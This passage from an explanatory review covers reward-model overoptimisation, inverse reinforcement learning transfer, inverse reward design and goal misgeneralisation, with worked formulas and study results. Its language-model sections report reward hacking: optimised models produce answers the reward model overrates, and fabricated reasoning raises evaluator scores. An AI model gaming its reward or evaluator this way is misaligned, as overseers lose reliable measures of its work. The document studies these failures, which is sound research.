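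More recent games show how much KataGo's strength depends on the kind of position. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a July 2026 exhibition match in which he had a two-stone head start. Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with that head start. So the best human needs a head start of about two stones in ordinary play, while in the earlier experiment an expert who knew about rings could give a different version of KataGo nine stones and still win. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that a month later the former world champion Ke Jie claimed people can beat today's top programs even from nine stones behind by deliberately playing badly, though he didn't demonstrate the method. KataGo's training site reported in September 2026 that the project had moved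 to transformer networks. The attacks described here predate those networks, but the vision transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that the new networks are safe.

### Choosing the best of n answers

A Go program that searches deeper eventually reaches positions where the result is obvious. Language models usually have no such check. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers for which people have said which they prefer. It gives each complete answer a score, and training adjusts the scores so that the difference between them predicts the preference:

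P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that 73% of people would choose A.

The simplest way to use these scores is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers to the same prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to write higher-scoring answers. In both cases, a larger search finds answers that the reward model scores higher, but nothing in the search checks whether those answers are better.

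To measure what happens to true quality, researchers would need an enormous number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. Reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters then learned from those labels, and the researchers selected answers with these smaller models. For best-of-n, the true quality of the selected answers followed a simple curve:

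true quality = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model usually writes. For best-of-n,

d² = ln n − (n − 1) / n

The constant α determines how quickly quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly further selection lowers it. A quality of 0 is the original model's average, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then found that it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

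Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. Quality peaks at d = 2, where α − 2βd = 0. The divergence is then 4, and n is about 148.

| Answers compared (n) | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

With these constants, choosing from 10,000 answers gives a slightly worse result than choosing from ten and takes 1,000 times as much computation. The reward model's own score keeps rising throughout, so developers who watched only that score would not notice the problem.

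### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Random error alone wouldn't produce this decline. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, with both averaging zero. If both also follow a bell curve, the expected true quality of an answer is

score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one with a score of 6 has an expected quality of 3. Expected quality rises by half of any gain in score, so more selection always helps a little.

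Quality can fall only if the score becomes a worse guide to it as selection gets stronger. Gao and colleagues expect this happens mainly because the selected answers move outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model could learn to score length highly. Strong selection would then pick answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. They offer this as an interpretation and don't test it separately, but it fits their finding that β fell steadily as the reward model grew.

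A developer may miss this problem in ordinary testing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a "reward-model generalization gap" between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the answers it trained on and how well it does on answers written by an optimised language model. Testing the reward model on new comparisons of answers like those it trained on can't reveal this gap. Such a test is like playing ordinary games of Go against a familiar opponent.

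"Direct alignment" methods train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods still show a similar rise and fall in quality, as measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the answers the optimised model now writes, and then retrain the reward model. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found a slightly different curve, d × (α − β ln d). If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal stages and retrain before each one, the curve predicts a final quality of

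k × (d/k) × [α − β ln(d/k)] = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k)

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round of human feedback adds less than the last. This calculation assumes α and β stay the same from stage to stage, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

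### Several reward models instead of one

Another approach is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and distrust an answer if their scores for it differ widely. Suppose three models give answer A scores of 9, 8 and 2, and answer B scores of 6, 6 and 5. A has the higher average (6.3 against 5.7), but B has the higher minimum (5 against 2). A cautious system would choose B, for the same reason that MRS.Q used the lowest of ten value estimates.

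*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining the reward models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, true quality did not decline under the last two rules, which are more cautious. It did decline under averaging when the researchers had reversed a quarter of the preference labels. Averaging lets one very high score outweigh the others, so an answer that only one model overrates can still be chosen.

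The decline was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty works much like stopping training early and doesn't improve quality at a given distance from the original model. If the same is true here, the ensemble may have delayed the decline and the penalty may have kept the model from reaching it.

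An ensemble also takes more compute to train and run. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a single network with three output layers reached a similar true quality to three separate reward models. This makes ensembling more practical, but the three outputs share nearly all of their network, so they may also share many of its mistakes.

Separate reward models can all make the same mistake, as ensembles of world models can. If the longer answer was better in every comparison, for example, every reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection from reward-model ensembles as partial.

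### New prompts and stronger optimisation

A 2025 review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, calls generalisation to unseen prompts, answers and language models "the central obstacle in reward modeling". Later experiments give a better idea of its size.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer models. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of each answer and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to learn from it. They kept 300 comparisons per prompt and increased the number of prompts from two to 1,000, for a total of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used each trained model to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest true quality it reached before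 further selection stopped helping.

More data raised this peak, but more and more slowly. Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound on the improvement that any method can achieve:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Further optimisation can help until K exceeds the other term, after which only more data can raise the bound. Even then, if p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound by only 37%. The practical advice is to let a language model move further from its starting point as the data grow, but only as fast as the logarithm of M.

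The bound assumes, pessimistically, that the quality of each possible answer is independent of the others, so comparing two answers gives no information about any third. A reward model that learned a general rule about good answers would violate this assumption and could in principle do better. In the experiments, however, the peaks followed the predicted shape. For the smallest reward model, growth with √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and growth with ln M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish these two formulas. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. As in the older study, a model's scores were treated as the truth, so the results don't measure any difference between those scores and what people want.

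*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a test with a larger change of prompts, in which the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The researchers trained a language model on medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of difficult medical questions. On the test questions, the true score and the substitute score used in its place both rose at first. The true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600, while the substitute score climbed to 72%.

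In a second test, with training on science prompts, the true score on new questions fell more steeply, dropping 22 points from a peak of 67.5%, even though the reward on the training prompts averaged 94.8% over the last 200 steps. The researchers report that the damage was largest on prompts from outside the training distribution. A written list of criteria therefore didn't prevent the problem that Gao and colleagues had found with learned scores.

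Some developers now use reward models that write out an assessment of an answer before scoring it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reviews work on these models and concludes that more reasoning doesn't necessarily make an evaluator more robust to over-optimisation, even though an explicit argument might help expose a flattering but wrong answer. An evaluator that judges a fixed set of answers well can still be a poor target for training, because training keeps steering the model towards answers the evaluator overrates. The survey also lists fabricated reasoning among the ways language models raise their scores, and an evaluator that gives credit for convincing arguments could be especially vulnerable to it.

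## Rewards inferred from demonstrations and moved to a new environment

A system can try to infer what reward people are pursuing by watching them do a task, whereas reward models learn from people's choices between finished answers. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued for learning from demonstrations in this way in 2000. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) recount in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the idea was that a reward function is the most succinct and transferable description of a task. For example, the goal "get to the kitchen" still makes sense in a new building where the instruction "turn left at the second door" is useless.

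Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has two stages. The system first looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best possible, or close to it. It then uses that reward to plan or to train a new policy in the new environment. Economists infer people's preferences from their choices for a similar reason. For example, a record of past trades isn't enough by itself to predict how investors would respond to a new tax.

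### Two rewards that fit the same demonstrations

Suppose the only way from a building's lobby to the goal is through corridor X. Every demonstration then goes from the lobby through X to the goal. A reward for reaching the goal and a reward for entering X both explain all the demonstrations, and a planner would follow the same route with either reward.

The owners then open a door from the lobby straight to the goal and wall off the far end of X. The first reward now sends the agent through the door, and the second sends it into a dead end. As in the ten-cell corridor, more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

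Many other rewards would fit too. A constant reward makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstrations. IRL researchers usually exclude such trivial answers by assuming that the expert chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one. How often the expert chooses each action then indicates how much better one action is than another, but more than one reward can still fit those frequencies.

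### Shaping by a potential

The remaining ambiguity has an exact form, called potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. When an agent adds up its discounted rewards, each Φ(s′) cancels against the −Φ(s) of the next step. Only −Φ(starting state) remains, which is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. According to Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and colleagues had proved in 1999 that only changes of this form preserve the best policy when the dynamics are unknown.

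The two rewards in the building are related in this way. Let γ = 0.9, let reaching the goal earn 1, and set Φ to 1 in X and 0 elsewhere. Entering X then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and going from X to the goal earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the reward for reaching the goal has become a reward for entering X. From the lobby, both rewards give a discounted total of 0.9.

If the agent applied the full formula in the new building, it would still choose correctly. It would get a reward of 1 for the door and 0.9 for entering X, but it would lose 0.1 for every step it waited in X. The discounted losses add up to exactly 0.9, so waiting would cancel the gain from entering X. Walking back to the lobby would also cancel it.

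The trouble starts when the system stores the shaped reward by state and action, without looking at where the action leads:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

T(s, a) is the state that followed in the old environment. In the example, the stored reward is 0.9 for "east in the lobby" and 0 for "east in X". The action that now leads through the door used to run into a wall, so its stored reward is 0. The agent goes into X and has no reason to leave.

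As Fu and colleagues point out, the equivalence can therefore break when the same action in the same state leads to a different next state, for example because a wall has moved, a leg is damaged or the floor is slippery. A new starting position doesn't break the equivalence, provided the system has learned the correct shaped reward for the states it will now pass through.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

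Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to separate the reward from the shaping. Two networks train against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's, and the policy learns to take steps that the discriminator attributes to the expert. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)], with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

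Here π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The function g depends only on the state, and h has the form of a potential, so h can absorb the shaping. After training, the researchers discard h and use g as the reward in the new environment.

Without this structure, f would converge to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which is just the expert's policy in another form. Fu and colleagues prove that the structure makes g equal the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the possible transitions link all the states.

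The first test of AIRL used small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal after the transitions changed. A version whose reward could also depend on the action produced a policy only slightly better than random.

In the second test, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze by going left around a wall during training and right around it at test time. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The rewards that could depend on the action favoured the old path, which was now blocked.

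The third test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which had learned to run forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 for an ant trained on the true reward. None of the other methods got it to move forwards. One of them, GAIL, imitates the expert without recovering a reward, and its policy scored −58.8.

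The comparison with GAIL is biased towards AIRL, because the AIRL policy was trained further on the damaged ant and the GAIL policy was not. GAIL produces no reward to guide such training, which is the argument for IRL, but part of the performance gap must come from the extra training itself. Comparing AIRL with and without action-dependent rewards is fairer, since both versions were retrained.

Restricting the reward to states also has a drawback, because the reward then can't penalise an action for, say, the effort it takes. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task with no change between training and test, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 with an action-dependent one.

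Transfer was less reliable in later tests. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a variant of AIRL that failed to relearn running with the altered ant, and suggests that the particular changes Fu and colleagues made to the legs may have helped their result. The variant reached the goal in the maze, but its performance varied widely. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that transfer depends on which algorithm trains the policy while AIRL learns the reward. Rewards learned with PPO transferred well between mazes, but those learned with SAC did poorly.

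### Rewards for places the expert never visited

A learned reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained several IRL methods on four short demonstrations of an agent moving to the centre of a flat area from different directions. AIRL's reward was high along the four paths and low everywhere else, so an agent that started between the paths got little indication of which way to go.

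BC-IRL trains the reward differently. In each round, the current policy acts in the environment and takes one PPO update towards higher reward. The method then measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's in the demonstrated states:

loss = average of (policy's action − expert's action)²

The policy depends on the reward that trained it, so the method can calculate how a small change in the reward would have changed this loss, then adjust the reward to reduce the loss. The loss covers only demonstrated states, but the policy explores other states during training, so the reward has to provide useful guidance there too.

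On the navigation task, BC-IRL learned a reward shaped like a bowl around the goal. Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting positions outside the original ones. After 5 million steps, the average squared distance from the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's. The AIRL figure is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.78 over three seeds. After 15 million steps, AIRL's policy had come within 0.08 of the goal. Its reward had a maximum near the goal, and the policy mainly needed more training to find it.

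The main experiment used a simulated Fetch robot arm with seven joints. The researchers provided 100 demonstrations of reaching for points in a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, then widened the cube to 0.25, 0.4 and 0.55 metres. The original cube has about 5% of the volume of the largest one. In the table, "new policy" means a policy trained from scratch in the test setting with the learned reward, and "old policy" means the existing policy without further training.

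| Test cube | BC-IRL, new policy | AIRL, new policy | BC-IRL, old policy | AIRL, old policy | Behaviour cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m (easy) | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 86% | 88% |
| 0.4 m (medium) | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% | 56% | 58% |
| 0.55 m (hard) | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% | 35% | 37% |

In the hard setting, BC-IRL's reward led to more than twice the success rate of AIRL's. When Szot and colleagues excluded the training region from the tests, the hard results barely changed, at 78% for BC-IRL and 34% for AIRL. BC-IRL's results varied considerably across its three seeds, with a standard deviation of 16 points in the first hard test, but the difference between the two methods is still large.

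In the hard setting, a new policy trained there on AIRL's reward did no better than AIRL's old policy. Learning a reward therefore doesn't guarantee better transfer than copying behaviour, because the reward also has to be informative in the new states. These tests changed only the starting positions and goals, so they don't show whether BC-IRL would work with a moved wall or a disabled leg.

### What a second expert adds

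AIRL removes the ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Demonstrations from a second environment can remove the ambiguity without that assumption. In the building example, one person walking through the new door would rule out "reward for entering X".

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when two environments are enough. They assume that the expert's action probabilities π are known exactly and that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, weighted by λ. Every reward that explains the expert then has the form

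r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where T is now the probability of each next state and v can be any function of the state. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v, so a single expert leaves one free number per state.

A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics gives a second formula for r. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each pair of state and action, with two unknowns per state. In a corridor with ten cells and two actions, there are 20 equations and 20 unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so at most 19 of the equations can be independent. If 19 are independent, the two experts determine the reward up to that constant. Rolland and colleagues prove that, in general, the reward can be determined this way if and only if 2S − 1 of the equations are independent, where S is the number of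 states.

Demonstrations from any number of experts can't fully determine the reward if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. A commuter's routes may show that she avoids walking in the rain, but not how much she enjoys a sunny day, because none of her choices affects the weather. This gap matters only if the new environment gives the agent some control over the weather it experiences, for example by letting it choose where to live.

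### When the demonstrations are finite

In practice, nobody knows the expert's exact action probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this can badly undermine the condition. Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, and the expert earns a reward of 1 for each step in state 1. In the first environment, the action has no effect on the next state. In the second, the only effect is that one action in state 0 makes staying there more likely by a small amount β.

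The two environments satisfy the condition for any β above zero. But when β = 0.01, the reverse of the true reward, which gives −1 for each step in state 1, still fits the first expert's choices perfectly and the second's almost perfectly. The true reward implies that the second expert chooses the better action in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, and the reversed reward implies 49.8%. The learner would need around 50,000 recorded choices in that state for the gap to be twice the standard error.

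The mistake becomes harmful in a third environment, where one action in state 1 leads to state 0 and every other action in either state leads to state 1. Under the true reward, the agent should stay in state 1. An agent that always followed the reversed reward would leave whenever it could, so it would collect the true reward only every other step.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the two environments are. For each environment, they consider all the reward changes that leave behaviour there unaffected, which form a flat space like a line or a plane. The angles between two such spaces, called principal angles, measure how easily the environments can be told apart. The first angle is always zero, because constants are invisible everywhere. The second, θ₂, is the important one. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under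 the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂ / 2)]

where η and σ depend on the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 90 times larger for the same fit to the demonstrations.

A single expert can be enough when the environment changes only slightly. The guarantee then depends on the largest principal angle between the old and new environments being small.

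Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the two-expert result in a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra cell. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the learner received between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations from each. When the winds were stronger, the experts' environments differed more, and the learned reward transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

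The bound explains this trend but gives little practical assurance about a particular reward. For the most common model of expert behaviour, it includes the factor exp(2RH/τ), where R is the largest possible reward, H = 1 / (1 − γ), and τ measures how much the expert varies its actions. With γ = 0.9 and R = τ = 1, this factor alone is about 485 million. The factor grows as the expert becomes more consistent, because an expert who rarely tries the alternatives reveals little about how much worse those alternatives are. The researchers acknowledge that the constants are large and describe a worst case.

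### A penalty that is too small

Sometimes a learned reward describes the task correctly only for one level of risk. *Generalized Inverse Planning* (Xie, Gao and Zhu, 2020) uses a task in which an agent should reach a goal without first hitting a bad state. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.8. If the agent slips with probability 0.1, any penalty stronger than −0.16 for the bad state produces the right behaviour. If it slips with probability 0.3, the penalty has to be stronger than −0.48. A learned penalty of −0.3 would therefore fit every demonstration in the first environment and fail in the second.

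The method learns a utility for the order of events in a whole sequence. In the test, it still produced the desired behaviour after the slip probability rose from 0.1 to 0.3, while a standard inverse reinforcement learning method chose a route through the bad state. The two methods differed little when the new slip probability was below 0.24, and neither learned anything useful above 0.85.

Xie and colleagues conclude that rewards for single states can't express such a task independently of the environment. But a penalty of −1 would have worked at both 0.1 and 0.3, so the problem in this test was again that the demonstrations didn't determine the reward.

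### Averaging the rewards that fit

A learner with only one expert and no further information still has to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and many IRL methods in effect pick one arbitrarily. A cautious alternative is to choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest, but this is hard to compute and can be too conservative. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose minimising the average loss over the fitting rewards. Because a policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, this is the same as planning with the average of those rewards, which they call the centroid.

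Averaging works well with only the two candidate rewards in the building. Suppose that each gives 1, once, and that the agent can walk out of X again. An agent that picks one of the rewards arbitrarily gets 1 if it is right and may get nothing if it is wrong. An agent that uses the average reward does best by entering X, walking back and then taking the door. It gets 1 if only entering X matters and 0.81 if only the goal matters, because it reaches the goal two steps late.

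But many other rewards fit the demonstrations, and the average depends on how the learner weights them. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1 favours some expert policies over others, although it seems neutral. Their own weighting treats all policies equally in the original environment, but may not in the new one. With this weighting, if the expert always takes the best action, the average reward (the centroid) is 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 for every other action there.

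In the altered building, this reward would send the agent into the dead end, because the agent earns 1 for going east in the lobby and another 1 each time it pushes east against the wall in X. An arbitrary choice of reward would at least have had some chance of selecting "reward for reaching the goal".

When the expert's policy is stochastic, one version of the centroid is log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. Without its special structure, AIRL's discriminator converges to the same formula, and Fu and colleagues warned that such a reward may only encourage copying the expert.

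In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, an expert moved right for a few steps and stopped, and the new environment reversed the direction controls. They report that the policy trained on the centroid tried to replay the expert's actions as far as possible, much like a policy designed to mimic the expert. Replaying the actions is right if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but wrong if it wanted to reach the cell where it stopped. The simulations compare the centroid with mimicry, but they don't measure whether training on the centroid earns more of the expert's true reward than training on an arbitrarily chosen reward would.

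## Rewards that training leaves undetermined

Other evidence besides demonstrations can fit several rewards. A designer who writes a reward by hand has certain situations in mind, and the reward may be wrong in others. Researchers have studied this problem with a robot that meets lava its designer never considered. Even if the reward is correct, an agent may learn to pursue something else that coincided with it during training. Researchers have studied this with a game-playing agent that runs past a coin after someone moves it.

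### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who expects her robot to encounter only dirt and grass. Her reward encourages the robot to reach a target quickly and to stay off the grass. It doesn't penalise lava, so a planner that follows it literally will send the robot through lava if that shortens the route.

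The method in "Inverse Reward Design" treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment she wrote it for. If that environment had no lava, a reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there, so the fact that she left the penalty out is no evidence that lava is harmless.

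The reward for a path is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of cells of each terrain. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w the true ones. A robot that plans with w̃ in the training environment will produce some average feature counts, φ̃. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

Here w·φ̃ is the true reward that the robot would earn in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward:

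P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone reads the written reward, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Z(w) is hard to compute because each of those rewards requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore either sample a limited number of those rewards or run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had watched β expert demonstrations with feature counts φ̃.

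If the training environment has no lava, the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w), so the lava weight drops out of the formula. Unless P(w) links the lava weight to the other weights, its probabilities stay unchanged. The method can therefore establish that the lava weight is unknown, but the probability that lava is harmful must come from another source.

### Choosing a path under several rewards

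Suppose the goal pays 20 and each step costs 1. A short path takes 5 steps and crosses 3 lava cells, while a long path takes 9 steps and avoids the lava. The scores depend on the weight of a lava cell:

| Weight per lava cell | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| −10 | −15 | 11 |
| +1 | 18 | 11 |

A planner that takes the written weight of 0 literally chooses the short path, which scores 15, over the long path, which scores 11. A planner that maximises expected utility takes the long path if the three weights are equally likely, because the short path's expected score is then (15 − 15 + 18) / 3 = 6. If their probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the short path's expected score is 13.5 − 0.75 + 0.9 = 13.65, and the same planner crosses the lava. A worst-case planner compares the short path's lowest score, −15, with 11 and takes the long path under both sets of probabilities.

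A planner that maximises expected utility uses only the average reward, as with Lazzati and Metelli's centroid. It crosses whenever the average lava weight is above about −1.33. The average is −3 in the first case and −0.45 in the second, so the planner crosses only in the second. Its decision depends on probabilities that training did not inform. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use worst-case planning, so that uncertainty about the reward affects the plan even when the average reward is high.

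But worst-case planning depends on the reference point for the scores. If the planner scores every path relative to the short one, the short path always scores 0 and the long path scores −4, +26 or −7. The long path's worst score is now below 0, so the worst-case planner crosses the lava, although each of the three weights still ranks the two paths as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results with the average feature counts from training. They think this worked because the test maps usually allowed a path similar to those in training, and they expect the best reference point to vary between situations.

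The planner's caution also depends on how many candidate rewards it samples. If a weight of −10 has a probability of 0.05, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time, and 100 samples about 0.6% of the time. The planner was more reliable when it took the worst weight separately at each step than when it did so once for the whole path. The researchers suggest this is because no single sample then has to contain a bad weight for every terrain.

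### What the robot did in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the area of the test maps. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava as a separate terrain. In another version, it had two sensors that gave the same reading on every familiar terrain, but one classified lava as grass and the other as the target. Rewards based on either sensor fit the training map equally well, so the cautious planner headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

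In two harder versions, the robot observed 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain, and had no lava indicator. The designer's reward came either from a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain or from a classifier that sorted each cell into a familiar category.

The cautious planner entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The linear formula gave results close to those of the simple versions, but every method did much worse with the classifier. A classifier trained without lava must label it as something familiar, and in most maps it had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as a target.

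These tests favour caution because the only unfamiliar terrain was harmful, so a robot that avoided everything new would have done well. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would represent what the designer wanted.

### A coin that moved

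CoinRun is one of the Procgen games. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced it, the player starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward comes from collecting the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place in each test level. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

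Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. It differs from a loss of skill, where the agent might get stuck or run into an enemy. It also differs from the lava problem, because the reward here was correct and the agent scored badly on it.

Many agents pick up the coin by accident, so the collection rate alone can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that made only random moves to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's small lead could have come from avoiding obstacles better.

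PPO trains a value function alongside the policy, and Langosco and colleagues found that the value function was also wrong. It gave high values to the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they let the agent pass through the wall at the end, it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the value was highest just before the wall. So the policy had learned to move right, even when this took the agent past the wall to which the value function had learned to assign high values.

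Replacing the policy with a planner would not have helped if the planner relied on that value function. A planner that used the game's reward function could have pursued the coin if its model predicted when the player would collect it.

### How much variety was enough

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the error, and that randomizing more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also coped with coins elsewhere.

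Other games needed more variety in training. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they placed the cheese across a wider region around the corner during training, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured what share of levels must separate the true goal from a false one in three maze tasks. Ordinary training failed until that share reached about 10% in two tasks and about 1% in the third. They also prove why a small share may not be enough. Suppose the best possible score on every level is 1 and training stops once the average score is within 0.02 of that. If only 2% of levels separate the goals, an agent can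 score zero on all of those levels and still reach the required average.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent has high regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on those levels more often. They prove that an agent whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum also has an average score within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

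In practice, all their regret-based methods worked on the corner task when 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest method could edit levels and knew the best possible score on each. It worked on all three tasks at every nonzero share they tested, down to 0.001%.

That method is less reliable when it has to estimate the best possible score. In the hardest task, the mouse collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. Most training levels had few keys and many chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but test levels had far more keys than chests. With estimated scores, the editing method did worse than ordinary training on this task, probably because the mouse rarely opened enough chests by chance to reveal the best possible score.

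All these methods assume that the reward is correct on the levels that distinguish the goals. This assumption is reasonable for a coin or a piece of cheese, but not for lava, because the reward lacks a penalty for it.

### Which goal an agent learns

If several goals are consistent with an agent's training, its network and learning algorithm determine which one it pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem, which matched the original line in colour but not in shape, 89% of the time.

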